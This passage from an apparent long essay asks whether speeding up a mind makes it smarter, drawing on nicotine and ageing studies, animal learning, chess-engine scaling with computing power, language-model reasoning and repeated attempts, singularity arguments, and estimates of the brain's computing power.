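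Experimenters can test Jensen's theory by speeding people up and seeing whether their intelligence scores rise. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in a double-blind experiment that compared nicotine, absorbed through the skin, with a placebo. On nicotine, people responded faster in a memory task, and a brain wave that follows the appearance of each item came sooner, but their intelligence scores did not change significantly. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the result contradicts the theory that greater speed causes greater intelligence, and suggested that brain structure affects both speed and intelligence.

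The conclusion is stronger than the data. According to a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, in *Faster equals smarter*, there were only 47 participants, and the test for an effect on scores gave p = .078, not far from the usual threshold of .05. The theory also predicts only a small change. Suppose that nicotine makes people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and that a correlation of 0.4 is entirely causal. Scores should then rise by

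0.33 × 0.4 × 15 ≈ 2 IQ points,

which an experiment of this size could easily miss. It is good evidence against a large effect of speed on intelligence, but not against a small one.

An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found the opposite. People scored significantly higher on reasoning when they smoked than when they didn't. But participants can tell whether they are smoking, and regular smokers may do worse than usual when they can't smoke.

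Nicotine also affects more than mental speed. Vangkilde, Bundesen and Coull warned in *Prompt but inefficient* that its apparent benefits for attention may come partly from faster movement, and Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes an experiment on 24 non-smokers in which nicotine made performance faster but worse. The change in brain-wave timing suggests that Schubert and colleagues sped up more than people's finger movements. But because nicotine speeds up one process and disrupts another, we can learn little from it about what speed alone would do.

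### Slower with age

Ageing changes speed much more than nicotine does. In the Scottish sample, people aged 69 took 35% longer than 30-year-olds to respond in the four-choice task and answered 28% fewer test questions correctly. Some of this difference may be generational, because the older group was born in the 1930s and had different schooling.

Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, avoided that problem by testing the same people at about 70, 73 and 76, with full data on 628 of them. People with better inspection times tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.46), and changes in the two over the six years were more strongly correlated (0.78). This is the best support for the speed theory in the ageing literature. But the second estimate is imprecise (p = .035), and Ritchie and colleagues said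 that it doesn't show which decline causes the other. Shrinking or damaged brain tissue could also cause both.

Older people's knowledge and response speed often change differently. To separate the two, psychologists use the *diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a process in which evidence builds up gradually until there is enough to respond. It splits response time into the rate at which evidence builds up, the amount of evidence the person requires, and the time spent on everything else, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger. In *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort*, the time spent on everything else rose with age in all three tasks, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.39. The rate at which evidence builds up fell with age in only two of the tasks, and the correlations were weaker.

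On some verbal tasks older people even think faster by this measure. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence across Different* found that they had an advantage in a task with nouns and adjectives. It found no advantage in telling real words from invented ones, although earlier research had. The results are inconsistent, but experience might help. Someone who has been reading for sixty years recognises a rare word quickly because they have seen it often. In such cases speed comes from knowledge, and a faster brain would not provide it without the reading.

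### What separates people from apes, dogs and elephants

Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Larger bodies may need larger brains just to control more muscle and process more sensation.

The total number of neurons does not explain the human advantage either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps because of the elephant's special needs for movement and touch. That leaves only about six billion for the rest of the brain, including the cerebral cortex.

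The number of neurons in the cortex is a better candidate. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, cite evidence that it predicts how well different species control their impulses and judge quantities. Crows and their relatives have small brains, but their neurons are packed about as densely as monkeys', and they perform about as well as monkeys on many tasks. Even within one order, the animal with the largest brain doesn't always have the most cortical neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) compared large carnivorans and found that dogs had the most neurons but not the largest brains.

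Extra neurons add computing power to a brain, but not processing speed. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people differ from other primates mainly in *information capacity*, the amount of information per unit of time that the brain can store and pass between its systems. Although this is a rate, they attribute the increase to more neurons, packed more densely, and do not claim that human neurons are faster.

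Evidence on neural speed itself is more indirect. Rethink Priorities estimated a roughly 70% chance that animals differ to a morally relevant degree in how they experience time, so some may perceive the world as if it were slowed down. The estimate draws on human reports of altered time and on differences in animals' behaviour, neurology and ability to distinguish events close together in time. Perceiving the world as slowed down would not make an animal better at solving problems.

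Experiments on learning show a much larger gap between species. In one task, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the odd one out. Cantlon and Piantadosi report these results:

- cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials;
- monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy;
- chimpanzees took 2,208;
- children aged three to five took about 200, and six-year-olds fewer than 100.

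These figures count trials, not minutes. A cat with a faster brain could finish 4,800 trials sooner, but it would still be guessing at the end unless it also learned more from each trial. It would have more time to think about each result, which might help, but only if it could use that time to find the rule.

Cantlon and Piantadosi used a mathematical model to show why memory might limit the ability to discover rules. The sequence abbabbabb, for example, follows the rule "repeat abb three times". To discover such a rule, a learner has to remember enough of the sequence that the rule is shorter than the part it remembers. In the model, this usually required a memory of more than four or five items. With a smaller memory, even a perfect learner could only memorise what it saw. The threshold depends on which basic operations the model includes, and real animals may find patterns in other ways.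 But baboons remember three or four locations in a tapping task in which people remember about six, so a threshold in this range could help explain differences between the two species.

Monkeys forget items about three times as fast as people do, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys. A pigeon whose whole brain ran nine times faster would think faster, but it would also forget faster and could hold no more in mind at once.

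Wiring may matter as well. *What single neurons can tell us* suggests that richer dendritic networks in the human cortex may explain some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* attributes human intelligence to subtle refinements in brain architecture. Cantlon and Piantadosi put more weight on quantity, because they found that other animals have at least partial success at nearly every ability that people have called uniquely human.

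People also learn much of what they can do from others. Children learn to use many tools by watching experienced users, and begin inventing their own at about seven or eight. Chimpanzees can benefit from teaching too. Those that have learned a token for "same" are much better at recognising that two pairs of objects are related in the same way, which untrained chimpanzees usually fail to do. The training didn't give them more or faster neurons. But apes that are taught even more directly than a child still don't reach a child's level, so benefiting from culture also requires a brain that can absorb it.

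### How much of the dog argument the evidence supports

Fairly good evidence from other species supports the claim that a dog's mind would not reach human insight merely by running faster. Animals fail at tasks that children learn easily because the animals learn less from each example and hold less in mind at once, and speeding up the whole brain would change neither. This is an inference, since nobody has tested it by speeding up a dog's brain.

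The further idea that dogs lack some mechanism unique to human thought has much less support. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, more of the same kind of tissue can produce abilities that look entirely new. A dog might then need only a larger brain of the same basic design and a human upbringing to think like a person. Other researchers dispute this, and no experiment has settled it.

The correlations among people cannot settle it either, because a correlation only reflects causes that vary within the group. Nearly all adults have a human-sized cortex and grew up among people who talk. These shared advantages hardly show up when psychologists compare adults, even if they account for almost all of the difference between a person and a dog. In the same way, tyre pressure may explain why one car uses more fuel than another of the same model, but not why a lorry uses more than either. Cantlon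 and Piantadosi likewise do not apply their own theory to differences among people. *Binet's Error* argues that even within our species, the mechanism that makes children more intelligent as they grow differs from the one that makes some children more intelligent than others of the same age.

People also differ too little in speed for their scores to show what a thousandfold increase would do to a person or a dog. A 30-year-old who is two standard deviations faster than average takes about 0.40 seconds in the four-choice task instead of 0.54, or roughly a quarter less time.

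## What the same program gains from more computing power

Running a computer program a thousand times faster is easy, though nobody can do the same with a dog's brain. If the program stays the same, any improvement must come from the extra computing power. Programmers have tried this most thoroughly with chess, where game results measure playing strength fairly precisely.

More computing power can leave a program no better at its task. Around 1950 Alan Turing devised a chess program that no computer of the time could run. Working out each move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds, which is at least 180,000 times faster. But Turing's program looks only two moves ahead, so it makes the same moves on the faster machine and plays no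 better.

Later chess programs are anytime algorithms, so a faster machine lets them look further ahead. How much further depends on how the program searches.

### What a doubling buys in chess

Chess programmers measure depth in *plies*, where one ply is a single move by one side. If a position has 35 legal moves, looking one ply deeper takes 35 times the work. A doubling of speed therefore buys

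log 2 ÷ log 35 ≈ 0.2 of a ply,

and a program needs just over five doublings to see one ply further.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work without missing anything. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, then examines another move and finds that one reply to it wins the program's queen for nothing. It can drop that move, because the opponent's other replies cannot make the move any better. In the ideal case, the program has to consider every move for one side but only one reply for the other. Searching two plies deeper then multiplies the work by 35 instead of 35 × 35, so each ply multiplies it by √35, or about six. Doubling the computing power now adds about 0.4 of a ply. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* also gives a factor of about six for well-pruned search in typical positions, which have 30 to 40 legal moves.

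Modern programs search the moves that look best to full depth and the rest less deeply, so an extra ply can take less than twice the computation. Doubling the speed then adds more than one ply. The program may miss a strong move that looks bad at first, until a later round of search goes deep enough to find it. The same improvement in hardware adds at least five times as much depth as it would for a program that searches every move, though the search is less thorough.

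Depth matters only if it wins games. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is x points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−x/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. An average club player has a rating of about 1500, a grandmaster needs 2500, and the highest rating any human had reached by 2021 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

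According to Regan, Ken Thompson, who programmed the chess machine Belle, had it play copies of itself that searched to different depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points on average. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) uses the same average to explain why chess programs' ratings rose linearly while computers became exponentially faster. At 0.4 of a ply per doubling of speed, this comes to about 80 points per doubling, which roughly agrees with what programmers expected from experience. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, counted on 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Osterlund, in *Elo versus speed*, cites an old rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling. He had made his own chess program about twice as fast by rewriting it in another programming language,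 and his first tests suggested a much larger gain than the rule predicted.

A gain of 70 points raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 60%, but each such gain requires doubling the number of operations.

### Where the gains flatten

Thompson and a colleague followed up his Belle experiment and found that the gains from searching deeper got smaller beyond depth seven.

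A later experiment, described in the blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, covered a much wider range. The blogger played two copies of Stockfish 8, a very strong free program from 2016, against each other, one with half the computing power of the other. The blogger then halved the computing power of both and repeated the match, twelve times in all, and added up the differences.

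| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

Each row covers a sixteenfold reduction in computing power. At the bottom of the range, sixteen times the computing power raises the program from the level of a good amateur to nearly the level of the best human players. At the top, the same increase adds less than a hundred points.

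The shape of this curve is more reliable than its numbers. The matches at the top of the range had only about a hundred games each, and their results disagree with those of the Stockfish project. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's tests, includes a match of a thousand games in which one copy of the program had eight times as long to think as the other. It won 561, lost 5 and drew the rest, a lead of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. If the program examined about a million positions a second and a game lasted about 40 moves, one copy examined some two million positions per move and the other 17 million. Over that range, the table's underlying figures show a gain of only 62 points. The programs and the opening positions may have differed, but the gap is too large for any single figure for the value of a doubling to be reliable. The project's own tests still show the curve flattening,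 since eight times the thinking time was worth about 390 points in much shorter games, compared with 218 in this match.

Part of the flattening may come from chess itself. Regan argues that ratings probably have a ceiling, because a strong program can force some draws even against a perfect opponent. If today's best program drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest, it would score 5%. By the rating formula, the perfect player would then be only about 510 points better, and no program could exceed that player's rating, however fast it ran. Regan thinks this ceiling may be near in chess but higher in the board game Go, where games last longer and draws hardly matter.

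The rest may come from how people build the programs. Developers test each change with thousands of very fast games, so they tune their programs mostly for modest amounts of computation per move. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at about one million positions per move in Stockfish 8, but not until about four million in another program, Houdini 3. How soon the gains from extra speed shrink therefore depends on the program as well as the game.

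The project's tests also separate processing speed from computing power. Eight processor threads running in parallel gave a lead of 179 points, while one thread given eight times as long gave a lead of 218. The parallel version did less well because threads searching at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and none can use a result that another has not yet found. Programmers have been good at dividing this task, however, so the loss is only about a fifth.

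### Depth against knowledge

Around 1990, two groups building chess machines disagreed about almost the same point that divides Vinge's defenders from his critics. Hans Berliner and his colleagues ran long experiments with programs playing themselves and concluded that small increases in search depth could not make up for a large enough gap in knowledge. They wrote that deeper search without more knowledge would not reach world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu's group expected the opposite, projecting that their machine would reach a rating of 3400 if its basic search went to 14 or 15 plies and it followed promising lines beyond 30.

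Hsu's machine developed into Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov, so Berliner was wrong about the championship. But Deep Blue's rating was far below 3400, and Regan places the outcome between the two projections. The designers also improved how the machine judged positions, so the outcome doesn't show the effect of speed alone.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It describes a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself and suggests a move for each position. When it plays its first suggestion without searching, its rating is 1658, a little above the average club player. Running the same network 100,000 times per move to explore possible continuations raises the rating to 3251. The network gets no further training between the two tests, so the whole 1,593-point gain comes from more computing power.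 On an ordinary graphics card, the longer search takes less than five seconds a move.

This is strong evidence that extra computing power can do more than make a program finish the same work sooner. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, however, so the gains shrank here as they did with Stockfish.

The same project trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2873, while the large one reached 3114 with only 10,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches had added 176 points to the small network. Even if every further tenfold increase added as much, the small network would need more than a hundred times as many searches to match the large one's result at 100,000. Each of its searches takes less computation, so the difference in total operations is smaller. The results still support a weaker version of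 Berliner's point, that extra search can make up for missing knowledge but the amount needed rises steeply with the size of the gap.

### Old programs on new machines

Another way to compare hardware with software is to run an old program on a new machine. The blogger hippke (2021) did this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* with Rebel 6, one of the strongest chess programs of the mid-1990s. Rebel was rated 2415 on a Pentium computer of that time. On the modern computer, it examined about 200 times as many positions per move.

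Rebel then played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, a program from 2021, on equal hardware. It drew 18 of them and won none. From this result hippke calculated that Stockfish was 941 points stronger, which puts Rebel at about 2689 on the modern machine. Two hundred times the computing power therefore added 274 points, or about 36 per doubling. Stockfish on the new computer was 1,215 points stronger than Rebel on its old one, and the hardware alone accounted for 23% of that difference. To play as well as Stockfish, Rebel had to examine 800 times as many positions.

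The opposite experiment runs a new program on an old machine. A 1995 home computer with a 75-megahertz Pentium could run Stockfish 8 at about 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds allowed for a move. At that rate Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 2980, so the new program on a 1995 machine would be nearly 300 points stronger than the old program on a machine from around 2020. This comparison combines ratings from different lists, and the blogger slowed down a modern computer instead of using a real Pentium, but the gap is so large that it would remain even if the ratings were off by a good deal. In a direct match that Regan mentions, a newer program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times faster.

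On this evidence, the hardware for superhuman chess existed years before the software did. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish could have matched Deep Blue on a 1994 home computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* later revised the year to 1997 and noted that the programs people had on their home computers did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006. Critics who say software is the bottleneck can fairly cite this delay of about ten years, though faster computers may also have helped programmers find the better methods.

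How much of the improvement in chess programs comes from hardware rather than software depends on the programs and the period. hippke found that an eightfold increase in computing power closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, depending on which rating list he used. Hardware's share was smaller for Rebel, partly because the gains from faster hardware diminish. Over a longer period, extra speed helps the old program less and less, while programmers keep finding methods that use the speed better.

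The tests in *Useful data* show the same effect between two versions of one program. In short games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In games six times longer, it needs about sixteen times as much. The extra computing power Stockfish 14 needs to match Stockfish 17 therefore grows when both programs have more time.

### Longer reasoning in language models

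A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does roughly the same computation for each one. On a faster machine with nothing else changed, it writes the same answer sooner, just as Turing's program would make the same move sooner. To get a better answer from the extra computing power, the model has to write more before it answers or try more than once.

Writing more helps because the model can use its own earlier text. To multiply 47 by 86 without writing anything out, it has to produce 4,042 in one step. If it writes out the working, it can find 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add them. Each step is easier than the whole problem, and the text keeps the intermediate results. Developers train reasoning models to work this way, often at great length, before answering.

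Length by itself guarantees nothing. Suppose that a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It gets all of them right with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Suppose a language model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, which gives it a 36% chance of getting the whole solution right. If it spends extra tokens checking its work and corrects half its mistakes, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole solution 60% of the time. For a 100-step solution, the same checking raises the success rate only from 0.6% to 8%. The benefit of extra reasoning depends on how well the model can recognise its own errors. Extra reasoning also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned and cannot work out, such as the result of an unpublished experiment.

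### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A model that fails on almost every attempt can therefore solve most such problems if somebody pays for enough attempts, and a faster machine lets it make more attempts in the same time.

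If p = 0, the result is 0 for every k. Vinge's dog is in this position if its brain cannot produce the insight at all. A chess program that looked only at pawn moves would be too, whenever the right move was with a knight. For a language model, p is rarely exactly zero, because any sequence of tokens usually has some tiny chance of appearing, but this makes little practical difference. Repeated attempts work when the model already comes fairly close. If p is one in a billion billion, the model needs about a billion billion attempts, and its prospects are no better than those of the blind search through all possible programs.

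#### Picking out the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but this helps only if a person or program can identify the right answer. In the example with p = 1%, a hundred attempts contain on average one right answer, so a person who picks one at random is right 1% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

Some tasks have a reliable way to check answers. A computer can verify each line of a proof written in a formal language, and a programmer can run code to see whether it passes a set of tests. For an essay, a business plan or a medical diagnosis, checking the result may be nearly as hard as producing it.

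A checker that makes mistakes limits the gain from more computing power. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of a hundred attempts, it accepts about one right answer and five wrong ones, so a person who picks at random from the accepted answers is right about one time in six. Out of a thousand attempts, it accepts about ten right answers and fifty wrong ones, and the chance is still one in six. More computing power does not help beyond this point, but a better checker does. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the chance rises to about 91%.

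Without a checker, people can run the model many times and take the most common answer. This works well if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it is right 40% of the time and its remaining answers are spread over many different wrong ones, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common in a hundred attempts. But if the model makes the same mistake half the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer will be chosen.

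#### Attempts that fail together

Attempts by one model are not fully independent because they come from the same learned parameters, so a misconception that spoils one attempt is likely to spoil the others. Suppose two models each make a hundred attempts at each of a thousand problems, and both average a 1% success rate. The first has a 1% chance on every problem, so it will solve about 630 of them at least once. The second always solves the same ten problems and fails the rest, so it will still have solved only ten. Their average scores on a single attempt are identical, so that average is not enough to predict how much further attempts will help.

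Real models are likely to fall between these cases, with a good chance of solving some problems, a slim chance of solving others and almost no chance of solving the rest. The first few attempts solve the easy problems. Later attempts solve fewer and fewer new ones, until only problems with a very small p remain.

The same arithmetic explains why a harder problem can need much more computing power. Suppose that a solution needs several lucky guesses and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. A solution with three guesses needs about a thousand attempts, and one with five needs about 100,000, so each tenfold increase in hardware allows one more guess. If the checker can confirm each guess separately, the model can settle one before going on to the next, and five guesses take about fifty tries in all. Checking intermediate steps therefore helps as much in this case as a machine two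 thousand times faster would, and the gain grows with the length of the solution.

### Exponential hardware and steady gains

In chess, each fixed increase in strength requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, at least until the gains begin to flatten. Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other fields by collecting records of how much computing power people had used over several decades and comparing them with the results.

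| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Observations | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 33 | 85% |

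The last column shows the share of the variation in results that is associated with computing power. In every field, results improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. By these figures, making a three-day temperature forecast one degree Fahrenheit more accurate takes a thousand times the computing power. This is partly because a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height means calculating eight times as many.

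The evidence is uneven, with the chess and weather results the most solid. The protein folding result comes from only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 publications that Thompson and colleagues checked gave enough information about computing power. The oil result comes from one company. They had hoped to compare four, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its data looked unreliable. The oil figure also cannot hold for long, because a company that gained 43 percentage points with every tenfold increase in computing power would go from no successful wells to only successful ones in fewer than three such increases.

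Programmers improved the software while the hardware was improving, so these figures do not measure what a fixed program gains. With 200 times the computing power, Rebel gained only 274 points, about half the 560 or so expected from the chess figure in the table. Better programs presumably account for the rest. The 88% in the table does not contradict hippke's estimate that hardware explains only 23% of the progress since Rebel, because when hardware and software improve together, progress closely tracks both.

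Thompson and colleagues cite experiments within each field to argue that more computing power caused the improvements. The US weather service, for example, can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't establish the size of the effect in the table, which comes from comparing different programs in different years.

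#### Thorstad's 33 million

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses these results in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He says anyone who accepts it has to explain what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why a further increase of that kind would give machines extraordinary powers.

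If intelligence instead grows more slowly than hardware, then exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially. This seriously weakens any argument that infers exponential growth in intelligence directly from Moore's law. It weakens Vinge's argument much less, because he used the hardware trend to estimate when machines would pass the human level and did not claim that intelligence would double along with hardware. In chess, a steady gain of about 38 rating points a year was enough to take programs from novice level to far above the world champion.

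A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, draws a similar lesson from the straight-line growth in chess ratings over thirty years. It supposes that designing better machines is like chess, in that multiplying a designer's intelligence only adds to its output. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as some baseline would improve only three times as fast as one ten times as intelligent. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The writer says nobody knows whether machine design is like chess in this way, but finds it very plausible.

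#### Exponential on which scale?

All these arguments depend on how intelligence is measured, because the measure determines the shape of the growth curve. Walsh calls this a mathematical quibble. If intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, it grows only linearly on a scale that uses its logarithm. Growth that is linear on one scale can also be exponential on another, which weakens Thorstad's argument.

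Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of x points means that the stronger player can expect 10^(x/400) points for each point the weaker one scores. In chess, ten times the computing power adds 242 rating points, which multiplies this ratio by four. A program that improves by 38 points a year doubles its ratio against a fixed opponent about every three years. So as the programs' ratings rise linearly, the ratio of points they win rises exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and this ratio does so in the data he cites.

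The choice also changes the Princeton calculation. If a machine designer's output behaves like the ratio of points instead of the rating, the rate of improvement is proportional to about the 0.6th power of intelligence, and intelligence grows roughly as T^2.5. Doubling the time then multiplies intelligence by nearly six, compared with a little more than two in the original calculation. Neither result is an explosion, but they imply quite different futures, and the chess data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

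Hutter shows how far rescaling can go. Suppose that perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and that a program's intelligence I rises steadily towards it. Nothing explodes, because the program gets a little better each day and then stops. Now measure the same program by

1 ÷ (1 − I).

When I is 0.9, the new measure is 10. At 0.99 it is 100, at 0.999 it is 1,000, and as the program approaches perfect play it goes to infinity in a finite time. This is a mathematical singularity, but on the original scale the same program, making exactly the same moves in every game, only gently approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program that goes from 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better.

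One way the Stockfish developers compare two programs is to measure how much more time the weaker one needs to play as well as the stronger one. The result is the same whichever rating scale they use. The gap in rating points, however, can change a lot with the opening positions. With equal time, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points when games start from one collection of positions and by 72 when they start from another.

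A small difference on any of these scales may still be decisive. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to the upper limit of intelligence, a tiny advantage might determine an agent's survival or power, as a fraction of a second decides a race.

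## Forecasts based on hardware as powerful as the brain

Chess programmers can measure how many doublings of computing power separate a program from the world champion. Nobody has such a scale for intelligence in general, so forecasters have used the human brain as the target. They estimate how many operations per second it performs, extend the hardware trend to the date when a machine matches that number, and expect machine intelligence around then or some years later.

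### Estimating the brain's computing power

One method counts the signals that pass between neurons. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) made a similar count in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, he arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain at every task, given the right software, and put the chance that a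 machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

Kurzweil's figure is high mainly because he assumes a high firing rate. With the same 10¹⁴ connections and Carlsmith's rates, his calculation would give 10¹³ or 10¹⁴. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates about 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸. This is also high largely because of the firing rate, since it assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest a neuron can fire. At one firing a second, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

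Moravec started instead from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had written programs that do some of the same work. By Moravec's reckoning, the retina makes a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each:

10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴. As a check, he noted that Deep Blue's chess hardware matched a computer with a thirtieth of that power, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, since he had no independent measurement of how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

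Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is risky too. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had first scaled by number of neurons, which gave 10¹³, and later by volume, which gave ten times as much. Carlsmith found reasonable scaling factors from a thousand to a million. He also noted that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain, though he gave these figures little weight.

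The largest differences between estimates come from disagreement about how much of the brain's detail a machine has to copy. AI Impacts (2015) lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom, who wanted to emulate a brain and not just match its abilities, gave figures for the three levels of detail that their workshop's participants considered most plausible.

| Source | Basis | Operations per second |
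|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil | Connections and firing rates | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith | Connections and firing rates | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, in AI Impacts | Emulation at three levels of detail | 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ |

None of these is the minimum that intelligence requires. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you can study only a steel one. You might work out how many bricks would do the same job, but not the fewest that any bridge could use. More recent work has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convention because the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

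### The split at the 1992 workshop

Researchers already disagreed this widely in 1992, at a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines that Vinge cited. By his account, a minority believed that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority thought that single neurons might be more powerful than others assumed, in which case the hardware might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

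By Moravec's figures, supercomputers performed about 10⁹ calculations per second in 1990 and a few times 10¹² in 1998, so the largest machines of 1992 probably performed around 10¹⁰. On that estimate, the optimists' view implies that matching the brain takes at most 10¹³ operations per second, and the pessimists' view implies up to 10²⁰. Carlsmith's best guess is closer to the optimists' figure, but he did not rule out the pessimists' figure.

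A gap of ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, machines close the gap by 2025, and if it doubles every two years, they close it by about 2058. Kurzweil, who assumed a doubling time of a year or less, argued that because growth is exponential, even an error of several orders of magnitude moves the predicted date by relatively few years. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans about 13 doublings, which take 13 years at one doubling a year but 27 years at one every two years, longer than Vinge's entire 25-year window.

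### When computers passed each figure

Several supercomputers had exceeded 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech did so in 2004 for about six million dollars by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ in 2008. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, twenty times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Single chips have lagged supercomputers by about a decade or more. Carlsmith lists the V100, a $10,000 graphics processor, at up to 10¹⁴. Nvidia's newer B200 reaches about 10¹⁶, but in less precise arithmetic, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable.

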